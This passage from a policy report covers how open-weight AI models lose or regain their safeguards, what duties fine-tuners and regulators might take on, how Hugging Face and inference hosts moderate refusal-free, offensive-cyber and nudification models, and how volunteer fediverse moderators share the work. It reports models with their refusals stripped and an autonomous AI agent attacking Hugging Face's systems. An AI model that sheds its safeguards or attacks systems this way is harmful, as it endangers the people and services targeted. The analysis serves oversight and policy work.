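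Chae and colleagues also found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way which other models they used to build their own, for instance to generate training data. Someone fine-tuning the model then can't tell where its refusals came from. The problem is worse for models that have been modified at least twice, which account for 7% of downloads according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

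### Four duties and who could pay for them

A fine-tuner can reasonably retest the model after each change, record which model it was built from, pass on that model's warnings and name a contact. How much work each step takes depends on who is doing it.

| Duty | For a hobbyist | For a company | Who could share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest after each change | Put a ready-made set of requests to the old and new versions | Repeat the tests, add some for its own field, and test again after any repair | The original developer could publish its tests, and a hub could run them on popular uploads |
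| Record the parent model | Fill in one field when uploading, or several for a merge | Keep a history of versions and training data | A hub could make the field compulsory |
| Pass on warnings | Link to the parent's card and say what has changed | Rewrite the warnings in light of new tests | The original developer could supply a short version to copy |
| Name a contact | Give an address or answer messages on the model's page | Staff an inbox and report inherited faults to the original developer | A hub could forward messages |

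The last three duties take a hobbyist minutes, so lack of time is a poor excuse for neglecting them. Testing takes more effort, and a single test can mislead. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random starting point, and at one stage the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. In Cao's experiments, runs that differed only in this way were up to 26 points apart. A hobbyist's rough test would probably catch a drop as large as the medical model's, but it couldn't show that the model is safe, and the result wouldn't apply to the next version.

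Damaged safeguards can be quick to repair. In *SafeTune*, one adjustment to the medical model's weights took 2.9 seconds and brought its HarmBench refusal rate back to 72%. But in a separate run, an uncalibrated version of the same repair cut refusals to 13.5% and ruined the model's medical knowledge, so anyone who applies a repair needs to test the model again.

Han and Takahashi made one small patch for each original model and applied it to that model's derivatives without further training. The patch raised the Llama derivatives' average safety score by 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it. On the Qwen derivatives, gains in safety came with a sharper trade-off against general ability and willingness to answer harmless requests. An original developer that published such a patch, along with tests to check it, could save thousands of fine-tuners from solving the same problem separately.

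### Should regulators place duties on fine-tuners directly?

Williams and colleagues consider this question for "downstream developers", who include people who fine-tune someone else's model or build tools around it. If the law covers only original developers, a regulator may be unable to act when somebody else makes a model dangerous. A company could even set up a subsidiary to do training that the company itself is forbidden to do. Placing legal duties directly on downstream developers would close these gaps and make clear to well-meaning fine-tuners what they are required to do. Even a registration requirement would help regulators learn who is modifying models and how.

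The main argument against regulating fine-tuners directly is that there are so many of them and they vary so much. Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, which might leave the market, or ignore the rules if they thought enforcement was unlikely. Regulators would need many more staff, and there may not be enough experts to prepare and check detailed safety arguments for so many models. Fine-tuners also may not know enough about the original model to find the risks they have created.

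Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance. It would advise fine-tuners to choose models whose developers provide documentation and accept incident reports, update that documentation, and investigate if they suspect a change has increased the risk. It would also advise original developers to recommend tests and warn fine-tuners about risky modifications where they can.

Williams and colleagues want governments that regulate original developers to require risk assessments that account for later modification. They also list stronger controls, such as vetting fine-tuners, monitoring their changes and withdrawing access, but concede that many such measures would be impractical for open models.

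They would introduce direct rules for a small group of fine-tuners only if modified models caused enough harm despite the other measures. The rules would cover a fine-tuner only if the original model was already regulated and the fine-tuner either had knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had another reason to believe that the risk had become unacceptable. A covered fine-tuner would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or under control. One suggested warning sign is heavy use of computing power, but Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the modifications most damaging to safety need very little computing power, so they also fall below the EU's threshold.

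This plan spares most hobbyists, but it deals badly with safeguards weakened by accident. A fine-tuner who tests a model and finds weakened refusals may come under the rules because they now know about the problem, while one who never tests can plead ignorance, unless a regulator decides that the published research is reason enough to suspect a problem. A modest duty to retest, using tests supplied by the original developer, would remove this incentive not to test. It would also reduce the risk of waiting for evidence of harm, which may be slow to arrive because injuries are so hard to trace back to a modified model.

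## What can hosts see and stop?

Most fine-tuners and end users depend on other people's computers. Fine-tuners who want an audience upload their models to a hub, and users without an expensive machine pay an inference host to run the model. Hubs and inference hosts can both act on abuse that the original developer never hears about, but they do so in very different ways.

### How a hub responds to a harmful model

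A hub's response to abuse starts with its published rules. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, part of an independent archive of companies' terms, preserves the May 2026 wording of Hugging Face's content policy. The policy restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and attempts to generate malicious code. It also bans sexual content made without explicit consent and all sexual content involving minors. Hugging Face reserves the right to act in cases the policy doesn't list. That is sensible because the technology changes so fast, but it makes the company's decisions harder to predict.

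According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use a model to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material before they upload it. It is less clear how a hobbyist would comply, since the model creators Kang and colleagues interviewed complained that they had no clear way to verify a model's safety.

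Hugging Face lets users report a model, dataset, demo or discussion. Its policy treats reports as community content, so a false or abusive report can itself break the rules. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists three things the company considers: where the model came from, how its developers handle it and how people have used it. Only the first two are visible on the site, so to learn how a model has been used, the company needs to hear from someone who has seen the harm.

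Scanning fills only part of this gap. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, explains that a security company, Protect AI, scans models on the Hugging Face hub for malicious code. The scan protects people who download the files, but it doesn't test what a model will write or draw, which requires running the model. Even if Hugging Face tested only the 1.5% of repositories that account for nearly all downloads, it would have close to 50,000 models to examine.

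If moderators decide a flagged model is a problem, they have several options short of removal. They can make it less prominent in the site's listings, or ask the uploader to make it private or put it behind a gate, where people must accept conditions before downloading. A gate works well when a cautious researcher uploads a risky model, but it does little when the uploader wants the model to spread, because the uploader sets the conditions.

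Hugging Face can disable access to a model and suspend or close the uploader's account. An uploader who disagrees can complain by email or go to a certified out-of-court settlement body. Hugging Face's policy sets a timetable for copyright disputes, in which a claimant has 14 US business days to take legal action after a valid counter-notice. It sets no comparable notice periods or deadlines for complaints about other moderation decisions.

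### "Unrestricted" or "designed for attack"?

The word "designed" in the policy matters most for models without refusals. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported on 11 November that in July the site had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Many were still there in November. They made up about 0.2% of the models on the site, but that share understates their importance, since four of the thirty models at the top of the site's list in October advertised in their names that their safeguards had been removed. The count also depends on uploaders' labels and leaves out models that lost their safeguards by accident.

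In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated that it was meant for offensive cyber operations. Another version of GLM-5.3 without refusals, by the same uploader, stayed up behind a gate. Models from other uploaders with equally explicit labels also stayed up. One was labeled as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only the first.

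An unrestricted model answers whatever the user asks, while a model designed for attack has been built or promoted for breaking into systems. The distinction is reasonable in principle, because a general model without refusals will help with a crime novel, a medical question or a burglary, and its maker may have had none of these uses in mind. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that removal only "turns a model into an answering machine".

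Security staff also have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent attacked Hugging Face, carrying out tens of thousands of actions on its systems. The guardrails on American models hindered the company's defence, so it turned to a Chinese open model. This is a good argument for giving defenders capable models that they can run on their own terms, but a weaker one for offering the public thousands of models with their guardrails removed.

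In Stokel-Walker's report, Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, argued against hubs distributing models with their safeguards removed. He conceded that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but said a hub makes these models available to everyone who couldn't or wouldn't have done so. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped to explain how refusals work inside a model, admitted feeling "a bit torn".

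GitHub, a code-sharing site, has faced the same question for longer with hacking tools. It allows material with both defensive and offensive uses and assumes good intentions, but may restrict specific items in rare cases of very widespread abuse. It does not allow direct support for unlawful attacks. For AI tools that produce sexual images of people without their consent, GitHub considers a project's context, including how its makers configure and market it.

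Moderators probably rely on how a model is marketed because that is easy to check, but an uploader can change the name and keep the same model. A hub could also consider how capable the underlying model is. A small, old model without refusals adds little to what a search engine offers, whereas a copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed can build working attacks on a browser. Hugging Face could put a stricter gate on the few most capable model families without judging each uploader's intent. This would still inconvenience some honest researchers, and Hugging Face would have to choose a capability threshold and keep updating it.

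### Deepfake models and the payment companies

The uploader's purpose is much easier to establish when a model is made to depict one particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins et al., 2025) examined the names, tags, descriptions and download counts of publicly downloadable image models on Hugging Face and Civitai. It found almost 35,000 variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total, or about 430 times each on average. Most were small adapters that someone with a good home computer could train in about fifteen minutes.

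The targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to social media users with fairly small followings, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. Many models had tags such as "porn" or "nude", although both sites' terms prohibited sexual images of people without their consent. The researchers couldn't see what people made with the models, how many images each download led to, or anything people shared privately. But they identified these models without running any of them, so the sites could have done the same by searching their own listings.

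Hugging Face was still hosting tools for making fake nude images almost a year after reporters alerted it to similar ones. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported on models for making pornographic deepfakes of celebrities, including teenagers. The company removed some of the models that reporters sent it, but not all, and did not ban the uploaders. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described tools for making fake nude images of the former official, sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge.

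In May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users responded by copying thousands of the models to Hugging Face. Partnership on AI's map of the open-model chain doesn't include payment companies, yet they got a result that Civitai's own terms had not. They can put this pressure only on a hub that needs their services, and they aren't accountable to the people in the pictures or to the people whose models are removed. A processor worried about its reputation may also object to lawful material.

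### When a hub also runs the model

Hugging Face stores model files, but it also offers Spaces, small applications that people can use in a browser without installing anything, and it supplies the computing power for many of them. When someone uploads a photo to such an application, Hugging Face's position is much closer to that of an inference host.

The European non-profit AI Forensics audited this part of the site in the summer of 2026. For the audit report, *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task and had a language model read the program code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked what came out, and none checked what users put in. The researchers then gave nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces an AI-generated photo of a nonexistent person and one plain request to undress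 them, and seven complied.

To learn what real users wanted, the team set up image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of generating an image. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. About 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress or sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, nearly always a woman. Roughly 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests concerned a recognisable public figure.

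The 73% is not a reliable lower bound, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. The figure comes from a handful of demos over one week, and people whom other services turn away may be especially likely to try a new and unknown one. A language model classified the requests, and the researchers checked only some of its answers by hand. They also could not tell how many of the photos showed real people. But even if the true share were half as high, a free image editor without filters would still attract a lot of attempted abuse.

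Senator Maggie Hassan raised the findings in a letter to Delangue (Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress, 2026). The letter cited press reports that Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards used by some developers of image-editing tools, but had said it was technically impossible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. Hassan asked for the specific obstacles. She also asked whether the company, the Space's operator, the model's developer or an outside service provider should prevent misuse, and how people whose images have been misused can notify the company.

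The company has a point that a single filter wouldn't suit every Space, since Spaces are programs by different authors and handle text, sound, images and much else. But it could instead require a filter in any Space that edits photos of people, offer authors a standard one, and withdraw free computing from those who refuse. Ready-made filters for explicit images exist, and most of the few authors who checked their results used one.

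Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the matter to the European Commission, to the media regulator Arcom and to Pharos, the police service that takes reports of illegal online content.

### What the law asks of a hub

Most legal duties begin when the hub learns of something specific.

| Law | What triggers the duty | What the host must do |
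|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | A notice identifying illegal content | Assess the notice, decide promptly, and give the uploader reasons for any restriction |
| US child-abuse reporting law | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material | Report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and preserve the report's contents for a year |
| US Take It Down Act | A valid request from the person depicted | Remove the intimate image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find copies |
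| Australian industry standard | Awareness that an uploader has broken the required terms | Enforce the terms |

The Digital Services Act has the most extensive procedural requirements. Every hosting service must offer an easy electronic way to report illegal content, and must tell the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Unless it is a small business, a hub that publishes its users' uploads also counts as an online platform and must run a free complaints system, cooperate with certified settlement bodies, prioritise reports from officially recognised organisations, and suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The heaviest duties, including yearly assessments of systemic risk, apply to designated platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, although the legal count also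 includes visitors without accounts.

Neither EU nor US law requires hubs to look for abuse in general. The Digital Services Act rules out any general obligation to monitor, and the US reporting statute expressly imposes no duty to search. There are good reasons for this, including privacy, but it gives hubs a bad incentive to look for less so that they have less to report. Fine-tuners who would rather not test their models have the same incentive.

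These laws also deal mainly with pictures and posts. A sample image on a model's page or a photo in a training set can be illegal. A file of weights is harder to classify because it can generate pictures but contains none. The EU's definition of illegal content is broad enough to cover a model that a member state has outlawed, but most models that can produce illegal images can also produce many legal ones.

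Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that are designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. Bouchaud and Semenzin say the ban is aimed at the companies that develop such systems and the people who use them, so it is less clear how it applies to hubs. California has passed a law that places a separate duty on hosting platforms.

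Australia has put the most direct pressure on Hugging Face. In November 2025, eSafety announced that the company had changed its terms after warnings that Australians were using models from the site to make child sexual exploitation material, including images of real children. This change introduced the uploaders' duty to minimise risk. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and does nothing, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Under its *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), eSafety can also demand documents about risk assessments and reports on whether compliance is technically feasible. Such demands would be a good way to test the claim that filtering is impossible. But the new duty didn't prevent the results AI Forensics obtained eight months later.

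Hubs face a legal obstacle in testing whether a model can generate sexual images of children. A tester who generates such an image has produced illegal material, whatever the purpose, and US law has long lacked a general exception for safety testing. Hubs must therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as the uploader's description, complaints, known illegal images in the training data, and tests with lawful adult content. A model could pass all of these checks and still be dangerous. In November 2025, British ministers proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations test models for this material lawfully. A similar exception elsewhere, limited to vetted testers and with strict rules for destroying the results, would remove one of the stronger justifications for not testing.

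### Hugging Face and Nvidia

Hugging Face may soon make these decisions under a new owner. On 3 September, Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for about $12.93 billion. Stokel-Walker wrote in November of its "purchase by Nvidia", but linked to the same announcement, which shows an agreement, not a completed sale.

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the hub would remain open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could keep that promise and still moderate more strictly or more loosely than Hugging Face does now. It has the money to hire more moderators. It also publishes its own open models and sells the hardware that other developers' models run on, so rival developers will want to know that it applies the same rules to its models as to theirs.

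### What an inference host can do

An inference host can see requests and answers, so it doesn't have to guess how people use a model from the model's name. It has three means of control that a hub doesn't have over downloaded files.

Logs let a host connect an account's requests over time. Two hundred questions about one company's systems may look suspicious even if each looks harmless on its own. After an incident, the host can use logs to establish what happened, give evidence to the police, or report to the original developer. Logs are also a privacy risk, especially if customers send medical or legal documents, so many businesses prefer a host that keeps none.

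A host can use a guard model to filter requests and answers while the main model is in use, and this filter continues to work even if a fine-tuner has removed the main model's refusals. But harmful use isn't always visible in the requests and answers. A customer may split a harmful project into innocent-looking parts, and some requests for help with hacking look the same whether they come from a bank's security team or from somebody attacking the bank.

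Customer checks can help hosts find out who is using a model. A host can ask for a company's name, proof of identity and a stated purpose, and give security firms access that it denies to anonymous accounts. These checks take time and drive away some customers, and a vetted customer can still resell access or lose a password. They seem worth the trouble for the most capable models, since neither a filter nor safety tuning can identify the user.

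Hosts differ in how far they use these powers. In 2025 Amazon told customers of Bedrock, its service for running open and closed models, that it checked for abuse automatically without staff reading their requests, and that it might report apparent child abuse material. By contrast, Abliteration, a small American company, began selling access on 31 August 2026 to a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals, for uses that include offensive hacking and security testing, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026).

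Even this host's models don't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm, and they produce no images or video. According to the company's own page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, customers can also write and enforce rules for their own staff, with audits and a separate key for each project. These tools help a business supervise its employees, but a customer with bad intentions has no reason to switch them on. Because the company retains no data by default, it also has little that would help anyone investigate later.

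The launch drew two objections, 商傳媒 reported. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, feared a grey market for companies that want models without safeguards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations was alarmed that American companies were commercialising dangerous capabilities without any regulation. No US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and the Trump administration's voluntary framework for pre-release checks doesn't cover open-source models. However, a regulator could supervise a paid service with accounts more easily than a download if it asked the company to keep records.

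Competition weakens a careful host's rules. If a closed developer suspends a customer, the customer loses access to that developer's model. But if a host of an open-weight model turns a customer away, the customer can take the same request to a less strict host that runs the same weights. The customer can also rent servers and load the weights onto them. The cloud company then knows who is paying and how heavily the servers are used, but it doesn't normally see the conversation.

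### Copies at home

Neither kind of host can control a copy that someone runs at home. F's downloaded copy of C's medical model will keep working as before even if hub D deletes the model or inference host E adds a filter.

Some models never pass through a hub. Of the 19 creators whom Kang and colleagues interviewed, 12 shared models on private servers of the chat service Discord, and six of those listed no other outlet. A hub's rules don't apply there, and only members who chose to join can report a harmful model.

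## How do federated social networks share out moderation, and how well do they cope?

Federated social networks have no central operator either, so nobody can delete a post or ban a person everywhere. The people who run their servers have had to divide up moderation since at least 2016, when Mastodon appeared. Most of them are volunteers, and researchers have studied their tools and workload in some detail.

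### How a post reaches another server

Anyone can use free software such as Mastodon or Pleroma to run a small social network, called an instance. Its administrator sets the rules and decides who may join. Instances exchange posts through a shared protocol, ActivityPub, so a member of one can follow people on thousands of others, much as customers of different email providers can write to each other. The whole network is called the fediverse.

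Zia, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing*, use an example to explain how instances exchange posts. Alice, who has an account on instance X, wants to follow Carol on instance Y. X forwards her request to Y, which notifies Carol. Y then sends X a copy of each new post by Carol, and the post appears in Alice's timeline. Other users on X may also see it, because X keeps a public timeline of all posts from the remote accounts its members follow.

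Each administrator therefore has to moderate both local users and incoming posts. Administrators can delete a local user's post or close their account for breaking the rules, but they can't close the account of someone posting from another instance. That person may not have broken their own instance's rules. If Y allows pornography and X doesn't, Carol can follow Y's rules and still post something that X's administrator has to deal with.

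Posts from other instances usually make up most of what an instance has to moderate. Zia and colleagues collected 9.9 million posts from the 30 largest Pleroma instances they could reach, and about six in seven came from other instances. They scored the posts with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates what share of human readers would call a text toxic. About 12% scored above one half, and instances received more toxic posts from outside than their own users wrote. "Toxic" is a loose label, since the instance with the highest share of toxic posts, 81%, was an adult site whose members talked about sex.

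### From deleting a post to cutting off a server

Administrators can choose from several tools, some much blunter than others.

| Tool | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | Removes a local user's post or account, or the local copy of an incoming post | Copies on other instances may survive |
| Labelling | Puts a warning on posts from a particular user or instance | Readers can click through it |
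| Silencing | Keeps posts out of public timelines, though followers still see them | Followers can still spread the posts |
| Blocking media | Strips pictures and video from an instance's posts and lets the text through | Does nothing about abusive text |
| Defederation | Stops all exchange with another instance | Cuts off everyone there, whatever they have posted |
| Shared blocklist | Applies other people's decisions about which instances to block | Their mistakes spread too |
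| Pooled service | Has an outside body scan or review posts for many instances | Needs money, staff and trust |

In practice, administrators use the most severe measure, defederation, most often. Hassan, Raman and colleagues (2021) studied 1,298 Pleroma instances over about four months in *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web*. Pleroma suited the study because most of its instances publish their moderation settings. Of the actions that administrators took against particular instances, 63% were rejections, Pleroma's term for defederation. The rest were nine milder types of action, including blocking media.

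### One administrator, many jobs

The same research group followed 1,740 Pleroma instances from December 2020 to October 2021 (Anaobi, Raman and colleagues, 2023, *Will Admins Cope?*). Of the instances that named their administrators, 72% had only one. During those ten months the number of posts grew by 60% and the number of administrators by 36%. Only 7% of instances gained any administrators, and many of those with the largest gains had fewer than 1,000 users, so the new administrators didn't necessarily join the instances with the most work. Two thirds of instances used only the default settings.

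One administrator is sometimes enough. Independent Federated Trust and Safety (IFTAS), a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, surveys them every year, and in its *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2026), 47% of respondents hosted fewer than 100 accounts. One person can probably moderate an instance of fifty friends. But that person still receives posts from the rest of the network, and IFTAS found that developers increasingly design moderation tools for the largest instances.

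Anaobi and colleagues also found that an average of 82 days passed between an instance's first contact with another and its administrators' first action against it. Administrators took 19 days to act against Gab, a network already notorious for hate speech, and up to 98 days for lesser-known offenders. These figures overstate the delay because they count from first contact, not from the first bad post. The study also left out the 55% of connections that predated it.

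Only 3.5% of the instances with usable data had a moderator who wasn't also the administrator. Among instances with these additional moderators, 38% had taken no action against any other instance, compared with 70% of those without. But they were hardly any faster to act, taking 103 days compared with 111. The moderators may not account for the whole difference, since more careful administrators may also be the ones who recruit help.

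The strain is more visible on larger instances. The services in the 2025 survey had one moderator for every 3,500 active accounts, compared with one for every 1,200 the year before. IFTAS cautioned that the change may reflect moderators leaving, services growing, or a different mix of services responding. Only 17% of the services had round-the-clock moderation, and only 8% paid their moderators, usually from leftover donations.

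More than 400 servers, hosting about a third of all known accounts, answered the next survey in October 2026. Hof (2026) reports in *Fediverse Report* that 65% of those that shared their finances lost money every month. Together they spent €85,000 a month and took in €37,000. On 58% of servers with more than ten accounts, all the moderators were volunteers. In the preceding year, 27% of respondents had felt close to burnout and another 14% had burned out. The combined 41% isn't comparable with the one in five who reported trauma or burnout in 2025, because the earlier figure didn't include people who were only close to burnout.

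Many of these volunteers also maintain the software. In the month of the survey, a flaw in the programming language PHP required urgent repairs, and the German instance Bonn.social closed temporarily while its administrators dealt with it.

### Local judgement and quick isolation

The network can isolate a bad server without waiting for a company or a court. On 18 November 2026 the FBI took over the domain of a Mastodon server that had hosted explicit and possibly illegal content. By then 92.6% of the services IFTAS monitors had blocked the server, according to IFTAS's *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain* (2026), so most people on the network couldn't see it. IFTAS was defending the network's reputation, and it didn't publish how long the blocks had taken. The server also stayed online for its own users until the FBI stepped in. Even so, the result is impressive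 because thousands of administrators make these decisions independently.

Administrators can also fit their rules to the people they serve. Nudity that would be out of place on an instance for professional contacts may be welcome on another, and a user who dislikes one set of rules can join an instance with different ones. In *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), one owner described changing decisions about blocks after hearing from the instance's two or three hundred active users, which is closer consultation than any large company could manage.

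The twelve people interviewed for that study, nearly all of them moderators, said they looked for context before blocking another instance. Some read its rules and public posts. One contacted its administrators first, and blocked if they didn't respond or were themselves the problem. Another, in borderline cases, would suspend a single user instead of blocking the whole instance. A mistaken block is easy to undo, and one participant considered the temporary loss of contact much less risky than leaving users open to harassment.

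Local judgement also limits the damage from a single bad decision, whereas a ban on a centralised platform applies across the whole platform. Hassan and colleagues found 1,200 instances that at least one Pleroma administrator had rejected, but 87% of these had each been rejected by fewer than ten administrators. Most blocked instances could therefore still reach most of the network.

### How much harmless speech does defederation remove?

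Defederation blocks posts from everyone on an instance, and most of them may be harmless. Hassan and colleagues scored about 59,000 public posts by 1,620 users of rejected Pleroma instances for toxicity, profanity and sexual content, leaving out single-user instances. Only 4.2% of these users averaged 0.8 or higher on any of the three. The other 95.8% had lost contact with the instances that blocked theirs, apparently because of other users on their instance. There were eleven harmless posts for every harmful one.

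The 95.8% figure depends on averaging each user's scores, so someone who posts one violent threat and ninety-nine innocuous remarks would count as harmless, although Hassan and colleagues at one point describe this group as having had no posts flagged at all. The scoring covered only text, so it would miss an abusive picture with a bland caption. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 still left 86% of users in the harmless group, which suggests that the basic finding is sound even if the exact share isn't.

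The administrators who blocked these instances usually had a reason. The researchers read posts from 92 of the instances and could classify 88% of them. Nine in ten of those were toxic, profane or sexually explicit. The case for defederation rests more on administrators' limited time than on the guilt of the users it cuts off. An administrator can't examine 1,620 people one by one in a spare evening, and an instance whose owner ignores complaints will keep generating them.

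Hassan and colleagues proposed that administrators try milder tools before rejecting a whole instance. Many heavily rejected instances were known for sexual material, mostly pictures, so blocking media would remove much of what administrators objected to and let conversations continue. They also suggested acting automatically against individual users after a certain number of reports. This would spare other users on the same instance, but a hostile group could get someone restricted by mass-reporting them. One moderator in Zhang's study had seen this happen to queer people on other social media and worried that it could happen on federated networks too.

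### Borrowing other people's blocklists

A shared blocklist lets a new administrator start with decisions that others have made. In IFTAS's surveys, the share of services using such lists rose from 50% in 2024 to 58% in 2025. Some tools update an instance's list automatically. One owner of a small server valued this because the team had no time to do it themselves.

Zhang and colleagues compared five popular blocklists. Seirdy's Tier-0 includes an instance if it appears on at least 15 of 27 source lists. CARIAD, from IFTAS, includes instances that a majority of its reference servers block. FediNuke includes only the most severe and notorious cases. The makers of several lists check entries by hand, but they often don't reveal whose blocklists they started from, so administrators can't tell whose judgement they are adopting.

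Individual instances are no more open about their blocking decisions. Of 1,807 Mastodon instances with at least ten active users, 20% published their own blocklists, and fewer than half of those gave any reasons. Among instances with over 1,000 users, 45% published their blocklists, compared with 14% of those with 10 to 24 users. The most common reason given was spam, followed by harassment and automated accounts. Secrecy may protect administrators from retaliation, but it leaves people on a blocked instance without a stated reason they can respond to.

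Counting votes also favours the people who cast them. The documentation for CARIAD acknowledges a bias toward the global north, and Garden Fence, another of the five, acknowledges one toward English. One participant pointed out that a list based on the largest servers wouldn't necessarily protect Black, Asian or trans users, because those servers might not have noticed their harassers. A consensus can also reinforce itself, because if fifty administrators import a list, their blocks may later look like fifty separate judgements in its favour.

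In 2026 IFTAS began to publish CARIAD at three levels of agreement, 51%, 66% and 80%. A cautious administrator can now choose the 80% level and block fewer instances. IFTAS has also predicted that new servers will need approval before they can exchange posts with others. Administrators would no longer have to deal with problems caused by unknown servers, but an honest newcomer would start with no other servers to exchange posts with.

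### Can servers teach each other to recognise harmful posts?

Large platforms use classifiers to sort posts. A volunteer can train one too, but must first label the posts and can use only those the instance has. Researchers have therefore tested whether instances could share what their classifiers learn without sharing the labelled posts.

The usual measure in these tests is the macro-F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to harmful and harmless posts, so a classifier can't score well by labelling everything harmless. In the 2022 Pleroma study, classifiers trained on a single instance's posts averaged 0.84 on posts from that instance but did worse on posts from other instances. The one trained on the adult site's posts scored 0.95 there and averaged 0.69 on other instances, presumably because people on the adult site use sexual words differently.

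Zia and colleagues then designed ModPair, a system in which each instance uses classifiers from other instances whose users discuss similar subjects. It identified the three most useful classifiers 83% of the time and raised the average score to 0.89.

*Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Zia, Castro and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment with FedMod, a system in which instances train a classifier together by exchanging its weights with similar instances, without sharing their posts. The experiment used 219,577 posts from 50 Mastodon instances, half larger than average and half smaller. Each instance was allowed only 128 labelled posts per task, about as many as a volunteer might manage.

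| Task | Each instance alone | With FedMod |
|---|---|---|
| Finding harmful posts | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Finding posts by automated accounts | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Deciding which posts need a content warning | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Sharing helped with every task, but 0.71 is too low to let a program delete posts unsupervised, though it could put suspicious posts at the top of a moderator's queue. In both studies, the labels for harmful posts came from Perspective rather than administrators, so every instance used the same definition of harm. To imitate the disagreement among real administrators, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels at random, and the average score of the classifiers trained alone fell by about 13%. The scores for content warnings are probably a better guide to how such a system would cope with real disagreement, because people add these warnings to their own posts according to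 what they consider sensitive.

Anaobi and colleagues took another approach with WatchGen, a tool that suggests which instances an administrator should examine. It was trained on past decisions to predict which instances somebody would act against. Of the instances it flagged, 88% had drawn some action, but it missed about a third of all those that had. The number of posts on an instance was one of the best predictors, so the tool may partly be identifying large instances rather than bad ones. When each instance trained its own version on local data, the average F1 score fell from 0.77 to 0.55. The researchers tested all three systems on collected data, and volunteers would still have to install, maintain and trust them.

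### What IFTAS built, and what it could afford to keep

IFTAS tried to provide help that people running single servers couldn't afford. It offered legal guidance, a forum called IFTAS Connect, and a tool called FediCheck that applied IFTAS blocklists automatically. Its most ambitious project scanned images and video for known child sexual abuse material, which requires access to restricted databases, trained reviewers and careful legal work.

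The scanning pilot ran for 26 weeks on eight services with about 450,000 accounts, 30,000 of them active each month. IFTAS's *Content Classification System Post Mortem* (2025) records that the pilot checked 1.86 million files and sent 53 reports, covering 80 files, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. IFTAS also notified the affected services and stored the evidence as the law required. The pilot showed that one team could do this work for servers with anywhere from fewer than ten accounts to more than 100,000.

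IFTAS's *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work* put the cost of the scanning technology alone at more than $60,000 a year, before legal advice and human review. That is more than four months' combined income for all the servers that disclosed their finances in the 2025 survey. IFTAS's full budget for 2025 and 2026, including scanning, was $1.2 million. The organisation had raised more than $400,000 over the previous 18 months, but its appeals in 2024 brought in just under $10,000. Foundations called the work vital but said it didn't match their funding goals. IFTAS thought it was at a disadvantage because funders preferred research or a particular cause to a general charity with routine bills.

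In March 2025 IFTAS ended the scanning project, FediCheck, and its help for moderators facing harassment, though it released FediCheck's code for others to use (IFTAS, 2025). The forum closed that October, partly because of money and partly because few of the several hundred moderators who had signed up kept taking part. IFTAS (2025) concluded that smaller groups might suit them better, so it set up private group chats for moderators. It moved the forum's library to its website. By the time it published the 2025 survey, its only full-time worker was unpaid.

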